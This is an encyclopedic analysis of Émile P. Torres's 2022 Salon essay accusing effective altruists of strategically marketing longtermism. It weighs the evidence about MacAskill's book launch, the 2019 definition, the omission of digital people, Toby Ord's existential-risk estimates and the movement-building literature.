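# Émile P. Torres's 2022 Salon essay on the marketing of longtermism

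## Longtermism, Torres's earlier criticism and the 2022 book launch

The American online magazine Salon published Émile P. Torres's commentary essay *Selling “longtermism”* on 10 September 2022. The essay is about longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. This view developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Torres argued that effective altruists choose their words, numbers and public faces strategically, and that the public should therefore be wary of how they present longtermism. Torres wrote it in response to the launch of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill that had come out in the United States on 16 August and in Britain on 1 September. By then Torres had been criticising longtermism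 in print for a year and a half, and much of the argument over that earlier work had been about what the word “longtermism” means.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

The philosopher Crary (2023), a critic of effective altruism, writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, founded the movement around 2010. Its members first worked on poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. They began with little money, but the groups around them came to direct more than $400 million a year. Over time, a growing number of members turned to the far future.

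The case for longtermism has three premises, which Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what people do now can change how well or badly their lives go. The second premise rests on how long humanity could survive. If it lasts as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, and the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions. The premises support a fairly modest conclusion, that the far future deserves much more attention than it gets. Much of the research motivated by these premises concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

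Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the long-term future are the most important consideration, not just one of several. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended it in a working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In one of their examples, only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, a low figure by the standards of this literature. Lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁶ lives in expectation, making it worth as much as saving a million people. The calculation depends on counting a happy life that never begins as a loss on the scale of a death, and on relying on expected value even when the probability is minute. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion holds under at least some other views of what is valuable.

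Many of the larger numbers come from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined “existential risk” in 2002 and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom estimated that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people (conscious computer programs) could one day exist. MacAskill proposed the word “longtermism” later, in October 2017, and in 2019 settled on the weaker of two candidate definitions. People who argue about longtermism may therefore mean MacAskill's definition, the Greaves and MacAskill paper, or Bostrom's picture of the future, and much of the quarrel with Torres depends on which they mean.

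### Torres's criticism up to August 2022

Torres initially supported longtermism. Writing as Phil Torres, they published an introduction to existential risk in 2017 that defended the general idea, and they spent some months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their first long attack on longtermism was a mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, published in early 2021. The phrase "mere ripples" comes from Bostrom, who had written that even the worst wars and plagues, however tragic for those caught in them, are ripples on the surface of the great sea of life.

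Torres said online that the mini-book's target was "Bostromism", which they described as having two main parts. The first is total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so that more happy people make a better world. The second is transhumanism, the project of re-engineering human beings with advanced technology. Torres feared that someone with power might believe it all, and illustrated the danger with a thought experiment by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany, because one millionth of an astronomical number of future lives is still far more than Germany's population.

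Torres brought the argument to a wider readership that July in Current Affairs, with *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. They started from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a funder of existential-risk research, that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Torres explained that the harm ordinary warming will do to people over the next few centuries seems negligible when weighed against 10⁵⁸ possible people. The essay also contains an early form of Torres's September 2022 charge. Some longtermists had begun to urge their colleagues to take climate change more seriously, and Torres quoted an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, who worried that a dismissive attitude could damage the movement's credibility and put off potential recruits. Torres concluded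 that the change of tone was “for marketing reasons”. The quotation shows one employee giving a reputational reason, and the same person added that existential risk remained much more important, but it is not evidence of why anyone else had changed their emphasis.

*Against longtermism*, the most systematic of these pieces, followed in the magazine Aeon in October 2021. Torres called longtermism “quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today”. Torres does not object to caring about future generations. Longtermists, in Torres's account, go further and hold that humanity can fail to fulfil its potential just as a person can, and that nothing matters more than avoiding that failure. Torres takes this “potential” to mean transhumanism, expansion into space and something close to total utilitarianism. Torres argues that, on this view, any disaster that leaves the potential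 intact counts for almost nothing, and almost any act that protects it becomes permissible.

By the time MacAskill's book appeared, Torres could treat longtermism as already explained. *Understanding "longtermism"* (2022) came out in Salon on 20 August, four days after the book's American release. It briefly defines longtermism as a "quasi-religious worldview" that makes the creation of digital people one of our chief duties, then discusses the people who shaped the view, including Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Torres also wrote that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had backed a congressional candidate from the Future of Humanity Institute's circle with about $12 million, and that Balwit managed the candidate's campaign. Torres observed that MacAskill had defended the far future in 2021 as *the* key consideration in deciding how to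 act, but called it *a* key priority in the book.

Torres thought the softer wording still led to troubling conclusions. One example was MacAskill's argument for leaving fossil fuels in the ground, which Torres presented as a wish to save coal for a second industrial revolution in case civilisation collapses. MacAskill does make that argument, but in the passage Torres quoted, he first names the warmer climate, then the used-up fuel, as things that could make recovery harder.

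### The replies and Torres's rejoinder

Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, responded to the mini-book within weeks. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Belfield (2021) granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom “strike true” but argued that longtermism no longer depended on Bostrom's assumptions. His main evidence was Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

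Belfield wrote that the argument does not need digital people, because trillions of future people are in prospect even if humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammal species. It does not need tiny probabilities either. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that good policy, such as strict arms control, might cut existential risk by between 1 and 10 per cent. On transhumanism, Ord had redefined existential risk as the destruction of humanity's potential and proposed a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with that potential before remaking itself or settling space on a large scale. Longtermists need not count it as a loss if people then chose to remain human and stay on Earth.

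Belfield's reply is good on digital people and small probabilities. Someone who believes the odds are one in six doesn't need Bostrom's multiplication, since a risk that size would alarm even people who care only about their own grandchildren. His reply is weaker on utilitarianism. He pointed to Ord's arguments from virtue ethics, conservatism and obligations to the past. These give reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but it is less obvious that they make the size of the future matter so much. A Future of Humanity Institute employee who also wrote against Torres, in *Remarks about longtermism*, thought it plausible that closer study would show some form of utilitarianism to be essential after all.

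*Remarks about longtermism* replies to the Aeon essay and mainly objects that Torres conflated longtermism with technological utopianism. Torres had based their account of "potential" mostly on Bostrom's early papers and Ord's book. Yet Bostrom does not use the word "longtermism", and MacAskill, who introduced it, meant it to be compatible with any view about how best to improve the far future. The employee gave the example of a person who values only worlds that contain exactly one jar of Marmite. This person would think one jar today is good but one jar for millennia is far better, and so could be a consistent longtermist with no interest in space or simulations. The post also answers the Germany example by arguing that the president cannot know that a nuclear attack would lower the total risk to humanity, and that it might well raise it. The employee conceded that early proponents, some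 of them well known, had overplayed the techno-utopian theme, and expressed some sympathy with readers who took it for the whole of longtermism.

Balwit objected to Torres's use of sources. Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but had cut the sentence's opening words, “for standard utilitarians”. They had also quoted his line about a collapse of civilisation being “a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind” and left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. And they had put great weight on a passage in Beckstead's 198-page doctoral thesis, where he finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. Torres had argued that this supports white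 supremacy, in a sense of the term taken from the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley. Balwit replied that Beckstead holds all lives to be of equal intrinsic value and was discussing indirect effects, other things being equal. In practice other things are not equal, since money goes further in poor countries, and Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to fight poverty there out of a graduate student's income of about $20,000.

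Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Torres did print Beckstead's words “other things being equal”, along with his statement that by ordinary humanitarian standards lives in rich and poor countries matter about equally. But Torres went beyond the source by introducing the passage as a claim that we should “care more” about people in rich countries. The two cuts to Bostrom's words are harder to excuse, because each changes what a reader would think he believes.

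Torres answered Balwit line by line in *A harmful idea*. They wrote that they were criticising the view Bostrom sets out, whatever he privately believes, and that they had argued at length that total utilitarianism drives that view. This defence fits the Aeon essay better than the Current Affairs one, which uses the same truncated sentence without discussing utilitarianism. Torres rejected the charge that they had picked the wrong target, replying that they had said plainly that they meant the longtermism found in Bostrom and in recent work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. They said they would even call themselves a longtermist of another kind. Balwit had also complained that Torres read philosophy papers as though they were policy advice. Torres answered that the study of existential risk is meant to change the world, and that some of its prescriptions had already reached people as powerful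 as Elon Musk.

The best part of the rejoinder concerns the first premise, that future people have moral worth. Torres wrote that most people will take this to mean that if people exist in a thousand years, they will matter as much as we do. On that reading, a person who hides a bomb set to kill a million people in the year 3000 does something terrible, but a person whose invention leads to a million fewer births that year wrongs nobody. For a total utilitarian, the two have done equal harm. Torres could not believe this, or that the death of their best friend is on a par with the non-birth of somebody who might have existed.

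Balwit's reply relies on the less familiar reading. She argues that extinction would be so bad partly because billions of people would never exist, and she asks the reader to imagine a world in which everyone discovers that they are sterile. Many people will share her sense that more is wrong in that world than the disappointment of would-be parents. But her position is contested in population ethics, and agreeing that future people count doesn't commit anyone to it, so better quotation would not have settled this disagreement.

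MacAskill's definition also does not settle what Torres was entitled to criticise. A reader commenting on Torres's announcement of the mini-book argued that if most members of a movement hold some unusual belief, a critic may fairly attack the movement for it, even when the official definition leaves it out. Otherwise any movement could escape criticism by defining itself by its least objectionable ideas. Another reader had complained that they could not tell whether the target was longtermism, Bostrom or utilitarianism in general. This reader partly accepted the argument and asked only that the critic say when they are switching from the philosophy to the people.

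### The launch of *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill wrote the book for a general readership. On the day it came out, he told fellow effective altruists that it defends longtermism in its "weak" form. He had explained his plans months earlier on the EA Forum, the public website where effective altruists discuss ideas and strategy. He wanted to use the launch to promote longtermism more widely and get journalists and other influential people talking about it. He hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals. His intended readers included philanthropists, policymakers and people choosing careers.

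MacAskill wanted to get his book onto the New York Times bestseller list. He cited research from 2004 which found that a place on the list raised first-time authors' sales by 57 per cent, and sales in a book's first year by 13 or 14 per cent on average. Being on the list also leads to more press. Months of pre-orders all count towards the list as first-week sales. They also encourage booksellers to stock more copies. Without them, booksellers might assume the book was just another work of philosophy, order few copies and run out, as happened with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after a tweet by Musk. MacAskill therefore asked forum readers to pre-order immediately, in hardcover if they could, because the hardcover list gets more attention. He offered a video call to eight randomly chosen buyers.

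After the book was written, Abie Rohrig joined the team to run publicity. Rohrig asked the forum which influential people should receive copies and which shows to approach, and planned a pre-order drive for the general public eight weeks before release. The team considered handing out bookmarks with QR codes at effective altruism conferences. It held back large giveaways until after publication because earlier sales had to be “organic” to count, meaning orders of twenty copies or fewer from individual accounts. MacAskill used different purchase links in different media because spreading sales across booksellers helps a book reach the bestseller lists.

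The book received a lot of press coverage for a work of moral philosophy. The New Yorker profiled MacAskill, TIME put effective altruism on its cover, and the New York Times published an opinion essay by him. Torres also lists the Guardian and the BBC. Crary mentions an appearance on The Daily Show and an endorsement from Musk, who called the book a close match for his philosophy. She describes the launch coverage as a coming-out party for a tradition that had mostly escaped public notice. Crary calls the book a best-seller. Around publication day, a forum reader saw it at number 52 on Amazon's overall chart, and MacAskill spoke of the launch's “surprising success”. We can't tell from a list of outlets how much of this coverage resulted from the campaign and how much editors would have wanted anyway.

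Most of these methods are ordinary in publishing. Authors ask their followers for pre-orders, publishers try to get books onto bestseller lists, and publicists send free copies to famous people. Other methods were less usual. According to the team, most authors do not push pre-orders so early because few people buy a book months ahead, but MacAskill could do so because he had an organised community to ask. He told its members that pre-ordering was probably the most valuable thing they could do for the launch, and local groups could spend movement funds on copies for their members. The cost of the promotion is disputed, with one figure at $10 million. The purpose was also unusual, at least for a trade book, because sales were a step towards persuading people of a moral view and, in some cases, drawing them into careers based on it. MacAskill and Rohrig described these methods and aims on a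 public website.

Asked on the forum whether he saw himself as a representative of longtermism or as an independent scholar, MacAskill said he had struggled with the question. He did not want to speak for a movement, but he knew people would hear him that way, so he weighed saying what he thought against representing the cause case by case. Another reader asked how the team planned to handle hostile coverage. MacAskill answered that some criticism deserved engagement, naming a review by the philosopher Kieran Setiya, but that clear misrepresentation was often best left alone. The reader then pointed to Torres's new article in Salon and urged MacAskill or another prominent longtermist to send the magazine a reply, arguing that many people would take silence as an admission. Torres's next Salon essay appeared three weeks after that article.

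## The charge that longtermism was made palatable for the public

Torres opens *Selling "longtermism"* with a question they were asked at the end of an interview about longtermism on the podcast Griftonomics, "So, what's the grift?" They answer by dividing the spread of the idea into two phases, a division that, as far as they know, longtermists do not use themselves. In Phase One, Torres writes, longtermists infiltrated governments, urged people into highly paid jobs so that they could give more, and courted billionaires. Torres calls this "wildly successful", citing Musk's praise, Bankman-Fried's fortune and a UN Dispatch article on the view's growing appeal at the United Nations. In Torres's account, Phase Two was the burst of articles by and about MacAskill in the summer of 2022, when longtermists began selling the view to everybody else. Torres ends by warning "Buyer beware" and asking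 the public to be as sceptical of longtermists as of Gwyneth Paltrow's company Goop when it offers a spray to "banish psychic vampires".

Phase Two certainly happened. In a review that shares the book's title, *What We Owe The Future*, Piper recalls that the book was advertised everywhere, whereas MacAskill's previous book had a successful but modest launch. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* treats publishing a book as an excuse for a public relations campaign, and jokes that by this standard MacAskill is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. Phase One was less hidden than Torres implies. Ord wrote *The Precipice* for general readers in 2020, and much of Torres's evidence comes from a forum that anyone can read.

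Torres also quotes a warning from the philosopher Peter Singer, one of the best-known effective altruists, that viewing current problems through the lens of existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that helps us survive long enough to spread beyond Earth. *The Hinge of History* (Singer, 2021) credits this point to Torres, so the quotation shows that Singer found Torres's worry persuasive, but it isn't independent support for it. Singer added that he was not suggesting that any present believers would condone atrocities. He recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people alive now.

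Singer's warning is about what longtermism might justify, while Torres's essay is mostly about whether longtermists are candid. A comment under a copy of Singer's article on the EA Forum is more relevant to candor. The commenter argued that if a moral view is dangerous but not false, people should probably "be strategic about how one discusses it publicly", for instance by preferring less public settings. The stated purpose was to reduce the danger. This is one person's opinion, but Torres says the attitude is common in the movement.

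### Marketing and manipulation

Torres's general argument starts with the movement's name. MacAskill has written that around 2011 its early members began to see that good marketing was important and took more care over names. They voted for "Effective Altruism" over alternatives that included "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network". Torres then says that marketing is ultimately about manipulating public opinion, and supports this by quoting advice to business owners on Entrepreneur's website that manipulation "is part of what you do".

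The passage comes from *Manipulation in Marketing*, an opinion piece in which Oldford, a business mentor, defends what he calls ethical manipulation. He uses the word so broadly that it covers Amazon recommending a book you end up loving. He advises readers to believe in their product, learn what their audience needs and provide it, which he contrasts with preying on people's fears. Another article on Entrepreneur uses the word more narrowly, calling marketing manipulative only when the seller gains at the customer's expense.

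Longtermists do manipulate the public in Oldford's sense, but so does anybody who writes a persuasive magazine essay. Torres needs to show that they do so in the ordinary sense, by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. That depends on what longtermists did in particular cases, and a definition of marketing can't establish it.

### The 2019 definition

The best-documented case is the definition of "longtermism". In a 2019 EA Forum post, MacAskill explained that he had first wanted the word to mean that long-run outcomes are the thing we should be most concerned about, a view that, according to Torres, he has called "probably right". He now preferred a weaker meaning, on which longtermists are particularly concerned that the long run goes well. Torres quotes MacAskill's reasoning that the weaker idea appeals to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, and that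 if the public accepted it and acted on it, "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve". Torres concludes that MacAskill chose it "essentially, for marketing reasons".

MacAskill does put these reasons first, but he gives others. He thought that even people who hold the stronger view find it unintuitive. He wanted longtermism to resemble environmentalism and feminism, whose supporters say that something is important without saying that it always comes first. The philosophies he could think of that do put one thing first were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to imitate. (A reader suggested Christianity and utilitarianism as other examples.) He also wanted to prevent the kind of confusion that surrounded effective altruism, which people still mixed up with utilitarianism or with earning to give (taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income). He wished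 the effective altruism movement had defined itself sooner. He also hoped that researchers would build a field around longtermism, for which they would need a settled definition.

Torres doesn't mention that MacAskill named the stronger view in the same post. He called it "strong longtermism", the name he and Greaves used when they defended it publicly, and added "very strong longtermism" for the view that long-run outcomes are of overwhelming importance. Naming the stronger view there makes it less likely that the weaker definition was meant to hide it.

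But other parts of the post would have supported Torres's charge better than the lines they quoted. MacAskill wrote that if a precise definition proved unhelpful, "we can quietly drop it", or seldom highlight it and bring it out when people grossly misrepresent the position. In the comments, he reported a survey that asked Americans with university degrees whether people in the distant future matter just as much as people alive today, and he cited the results as a reason to keep that claim in his draft definition. A reader warned that the wording would inflate agreement, because few people like to say that some people matter less than others. MacAskill agreed, but thought that whether people endorse the statement was still the right test for a definition.

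So he was checking his wording against public opinion, but in the same discussion he resisted a weaker clause saying only that future people matter to some degree. Economists who discount future welfare by 1.5 per cent a year could accept that clause, even though at that rate a person living 500 years from now counts for less than a thousandth of a person today. MacAskill wanted a definition that excluded their view. He said he would be most moved to change his mind if the weaker clause would win over a lot more people.

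Someone can promote the weak view while believing the strong one without saying anything false, because anyone who thinks the long-run future matters most also thinks it matters a great deal. But a newcomer might not realize how much priority the speaker gives that future, and MacAskill's position is hard to pin down. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a forum post, placed him and Ord in a camp that wanted effective altruism to focus entirely on the long term. Both commented, and the writer added a note conceding that this had been "a weak-man argument", one aimed at an unrepresentatively weak version of the opposing side.

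MacAskill stated openly that the book defends the weak form, but he did so in a forum post that few of the book's general readers would have seen. Democracy's *The Long Long Long Run*, a review of the book, raises a question much like Torres's, about a philosopher who compromises the logic of an argument to make it palatable. Piper complains instead that the book is presented as an introduction to longtermism although MacAskill's views are "eccentric" even within the movement. If so, the book is a poor guide to what longtermists think, but it also doesn't look much like a statement of the movement's agreed message.

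Torres would have called the ideology "potentialism", a less catchy name, because they think it is ultimately about realising humanity's supposed potential in the cosmos. The name suits Bostrom's and Ord's accounts of existential risk but doesn't fit the weak definition well. In Michigan Public's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now?* (2022), an NPR interview, MacAskill gives the example of burying nuclear waste so that it will not hurt people tens of thousands of years from now. Someone can care about that without having any view on settling the galaxy. "Potentialism" is also a slanted name, since it names longtermism after the part that Torres objects to.

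### Digital people

Torres next argues that longtermists have been "very careful" about how much the public sees of their vision, in which unfathomable numbers of digital people live in simulations on planet-sized computers powered by stars. The evidence is an omission. *What We Owe the Future* discusses digital minds only as workers who could keep research going, since we could add more of them as easily as Apple makes more iPhones. Yet in 2021, Torres points out, MacAskill and Greaves had "foregrounded" a future with some 10⁴⁵ digital people in the Milky Way alone.

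The figure of 10⁴⁵ future lives is the largest of six in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Greaves and MacAskill took the six scenarios from a researcher named Newberry, who multiplied the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of lives it could support per century. If humanity stays on Earth for 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, there are 10¹⁴ lives to come. If a digital civilisation spreads across the Milky Way and lasts 10¹¹ centuries with 10³⁴ lives in each, there are 10⁴⁵.

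| Where civilisation lives | Future lives without digital people | Future lives with digital people |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ expected future lives as their main estimate, rather than any of the larger totals. They also test their argument at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes no digital people and no settlement of space. They compare several ways of protecting the far future with malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives for every $100. At 10¹⁴ lives, $100 spent on finding asteroids yields 0.00003 extra lives and $100 spent on pandemic preparedness yields 0.02, so malaria nets do better than both.

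Their remaining example is artificial intelligence. They suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. The money would then lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. Multiplied by 10¹⁴ lives, that comes to a billion lives, or 100 for every $100. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. Without digital people or space settlement, then, their case for strong longtermism depends on the example whose numbers have the least evidence behind them.

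The book's argument requires much less, since Belfield is right that an Earthbound future is already big enough. Torres has a stronger case about what matters to strong longtermists. Greaves and MacAskill observe that in such sums, the largest scenario that you think has any chance at all tends to account for most of the total. They also think it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that digital minds will never be conscious. Someone who accepts both points will probably conclude that most of the people we can expect to exist are digital.

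A Reddit user asked MacAskill whether the book covered the population and well-being of digital minds, a topic that most people found "too crazy-weird" but that the user thought we should care about most. MacAskill replied that the topic was really important and that he had wanted to include it, but "ended up just not having space". He linked to Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which discusses what we should do if digital minds come to have much stronger moral claims to resources than humans. Torres guesses that "the real reason" for the omission was the fear of sounding too strange.

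Each explanation has some support, and the two are compatible, because what an author cuts for length depends partly on what readers will accept. MacAskill told forum readers that he had also lacked the time and space to rank the actions the book recommends, so he was cutting other material he cared about. But the book does discuss digital researchers, and a paragraph on whether they could suffer would have added little length. He also said that his main aim in six of the chapters was to answer someone who thinks it is crazy to suppose we can improve the long-term future. An author writing for that reader has good reason to use the available pages for less peculiar subjects.

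The claim that longtermists hid the wider vision from the public is harder to believe. In the interview on Michigan Public, MacAskill said that humanity might take to the stars and live for hundreds of trillions of years, with lives ten or a hundred times better than our best days. He also suggested that future people could siphon hydrogen out of the sun to make it last longer. Kleinman (2022), in *Philosopher William MacAskill on how to do the most good*, introduced a public-radio interview with him by explaining that longtermism favours work on future catastrophic threats "even at the cost of present ones". Digital people don't come up in the Michigan Public interview, but they had already appeared in the press. The article by Singer that Torres quotes discusses a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, on how our descendants, possibly digital minds,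 might fill the galaxy.

Torres asks whether criticizing the idea is "attacking a straw man" because the book leaves it out. The phrase comes from another of MacAskill's NPR interviews, which mentioned Torres's work. Torres quotes only those words, so readers can't tell which criticism MacAskill was answering. He was right if he meant that longtermism as the book defines it does not require digital people, but his own paper contradicts him if he meant that no serious longtermist gives them much weight.

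An author does not conceal an idea by leaving it out of a popular book if they have argued for it in public and the book's conclusion does not depend on it. But a reader who is thinking of donating because of the book's more modest arguments would still want to know whether the people spending the money give weight to 10⁴⁵ future lives.

### Toby Ord's one in six

Torres says that Ord "basically just pulled" the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* "out of a hat". Torres suggests that Ord might have picked that number because it is memorable as the odds of Russian roulette, high enough to attract money and attention from billionaires and governments, and low enough that people don't give up. For contrast, Torres cites the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of human extinction at perhaps one in tens of millions to tens of billions.

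Ord accompanied his one-in-six figure with a table of estimates for separate risks. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported that he rated artificial intelligence the biggest, at one in ten. EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists the other well-known figures, and the book's table also has two broad entries for risks not listed separately.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
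|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |

If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. That is 9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50, reduced slightly for the small risks, or about 82 per cent. The total risk is the remaining 18 per cent, between one in five and one in six. It depends heavily on the first row, the risk from AI. A reader who puts that risk at one in a hundred and keeps the other estimates will get a total of about one in ten.

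Torres has a point about the hat, because almost all of the total comes from the four rows with the least data. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes, so Ord had to use his judgement, and other people's judgements differ. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the chance of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Ord's one in ten is at the top of that range. Greaves and MacAskill also cite estimates of the risk of an extinction-level pandemic that run from one in 600,000 to one in 50. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is higher than any of these, although it includes some disasters that people would survive.

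The comparison with Tonn has the same problem. Tonn estimated only the risk of extinction, which is narrower than Ord's category of existential catastrophe. That difference could explain some of the gap, but surely not a factor of millions. The two men disagree about how dangerous the century is, and Torres gives no reason to think that Tonn's number has better evidence behind it.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, quotes Ord telling readers not to take his numbers as "completely objective" or precise, since they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". The post adds that people could anchor too strongly on his figures, a danger Ord did not mention explicitly. The figures do tend to be repeated without these warnings. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers group that Ord advised, wrote of "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century" when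 introducing its interview with him, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

So the number quite likely helped longtermists get attention. But someone can sincerely believe a number that is also useful, so its usefulness does not show why Ord chose it. An earlier draft with a different total might show that, as might a message in which he discussed what donors would want to hear, but Torres offers nothing of this kind and introduces the claim about Ord's aims with "it seems to me". The three advantages Torres lists also barely explain the choice of one in six, since one in ten or one in three would have been just as easy to remember and also alarming without being hopeless.

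## The charges about movement building, money and critics

Torres had no document showing why Ord chose his number, but they had many to cite for their charges about strategy, because effective altruists have written a lot about movement building. The term means work to increase the number, influence or resources of people committed to effective altruism or longtermism. Torres quotes articles on how to grow the movement, talk to journalists and avoid looking wasteful. Torres concludes that the "grift", at least in part, is to recruit prominent supporters, control dealings with the media, conceal off-putting ideas and end up with as much of the world's wealth as possible. Most of the quotations are accurate, but several look different in context.

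### The name and the advertising of earning to give

MacAskill explained how the movement got its name in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, a forum post of March 2014 based on old emails. In 2011 he and his colleagues were running two small groups in Oxford, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and the new 80,000 Hours. To hire staff, they planned to register an umbrella charity, which needed a name. They also wanted a word for the people they hoped to attract. The usual one was "do-gooder", and MacAskill told colleagues that "it sucks". Seventeen people voted that December, as far as he could remember. The shortlist had fifteen names, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly.

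Torres reports the vote and the remark about marketing correctly, but leaves out that the founders intended the Centre to be only a legal entity with no public presence, and that MacAskill thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on. The founders cared how the name sounded, but they did not expect it to become the brand of a large movement. A commenter under the post illustrated Torres's worry better, writing, perhaps as a joke, that the name made it easier to explain how working at an oil plant helped others, because the word "effective" shut people up.

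MacAskill himself wrote that 80,000 Hours had at first led with earning to give "very heavily as a marketing strategy". He said this in an article meant to correct the belief that the group mainly recommended high-paying jobs (80,000 Hours, 2015). Torres quotes this, and also MacAskill's statement that the group had once believed a large proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. By 2015 the group had changed its mind. When MacAskill asked the team what share of altruistic graduates open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term, the four answers ranged from 10 to 20 per cent.

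Torres doesn't mention the clarification that MacAskill added to the article that July, after a discussion on Facebook. MacAskill explained that by a marketing strategy he meant that 80,000 Hours often used earning to give to illustrate its advice and did not push back when journalists wanted to focus on it. He said the group had never pretended to be interested only in earning to give and had not set out to mislead people. He regretted the emphasis because the idea stuck so well that people thought it was all the group did. Torres says the strategy backfired because many people objected to working for "evil" companies in order to give the money away, which may be true but is not the mistake MacAskill described.

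A clarification written after complaints deserves less trust than the original remark, though the two are consistent. Even on the milder account, the group let a misleading impression spread while it was attracting attention. That is a good reason to be careful about what effective altruists choose to emphasise, but it is an odd example of concealment, because the idea they advertised was one of their most controversial.

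### Advice on growing the movement

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) is about when people with a good idea should act on it and when they should spread it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Torres describes as a longtermist at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it as a working paper for a project within the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement's main website published it in a series on the key ideas of effective altruism, so it was closer to an official view than an ordinary forum post would be, though nobody had to follow it.

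Cotton-Barratt describes each member of the public by how much they know about a movement and how favourably they view it. Publicity increases what they know, while what he calls advocacy improves their view of the movement. He says advocacy is "closer to brand management", so Torres did not impose the language of branding on him. In one of his examples, a movement has 10,000 members and will eventually reach a million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 people at once but put off 1 per cent of everyone who might otherwise join. At the movement's present size, that 1 per cent is only 100 people, so the opportunity looks worthwhile. If the effect lasts, the movement ends up 10,000 people smaller.

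The lines Torres quotes about avoiding needless controversy, conforming to social norms and getting "thought leaders" onside early are based on this reasoning, and Torres doesn't distort their meaning. Cotton-Barratt's main example was global poverty, but he thought similar reasoning applied to related causes, so Torres can fairly extend the advice to longtermists.

Some passages that Torres leaves out are more awkward for the movement. Cotton-Barratt thought "excising less popular ideas" could be a powerful way to help a movement grow, but one to use very carefully, because it would be easy to throw away something valuable. He also suggested that people working on existential risk should probably care more about choosing work that demonstrates credible ways to help than about having the biggest short-term effect. In a 2017 foreword, he explained that he had used global poverty because it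 seemed the standard example for his audience, although he had already guessed that it wasn't the most important idea to draw attention to. Without that explanation, a reader in 2015 could easily have taken the example for his priority.

In the same foreword, he tempered the enthusiasm for growth, writing that large movements are harder to coordinate and that the ideal community for some problems might be quite small. *Movement building*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, has a similar warning just before a line that Torres quotes, which says that 80,000 Hours rates building effective altruism a "highest priority area".

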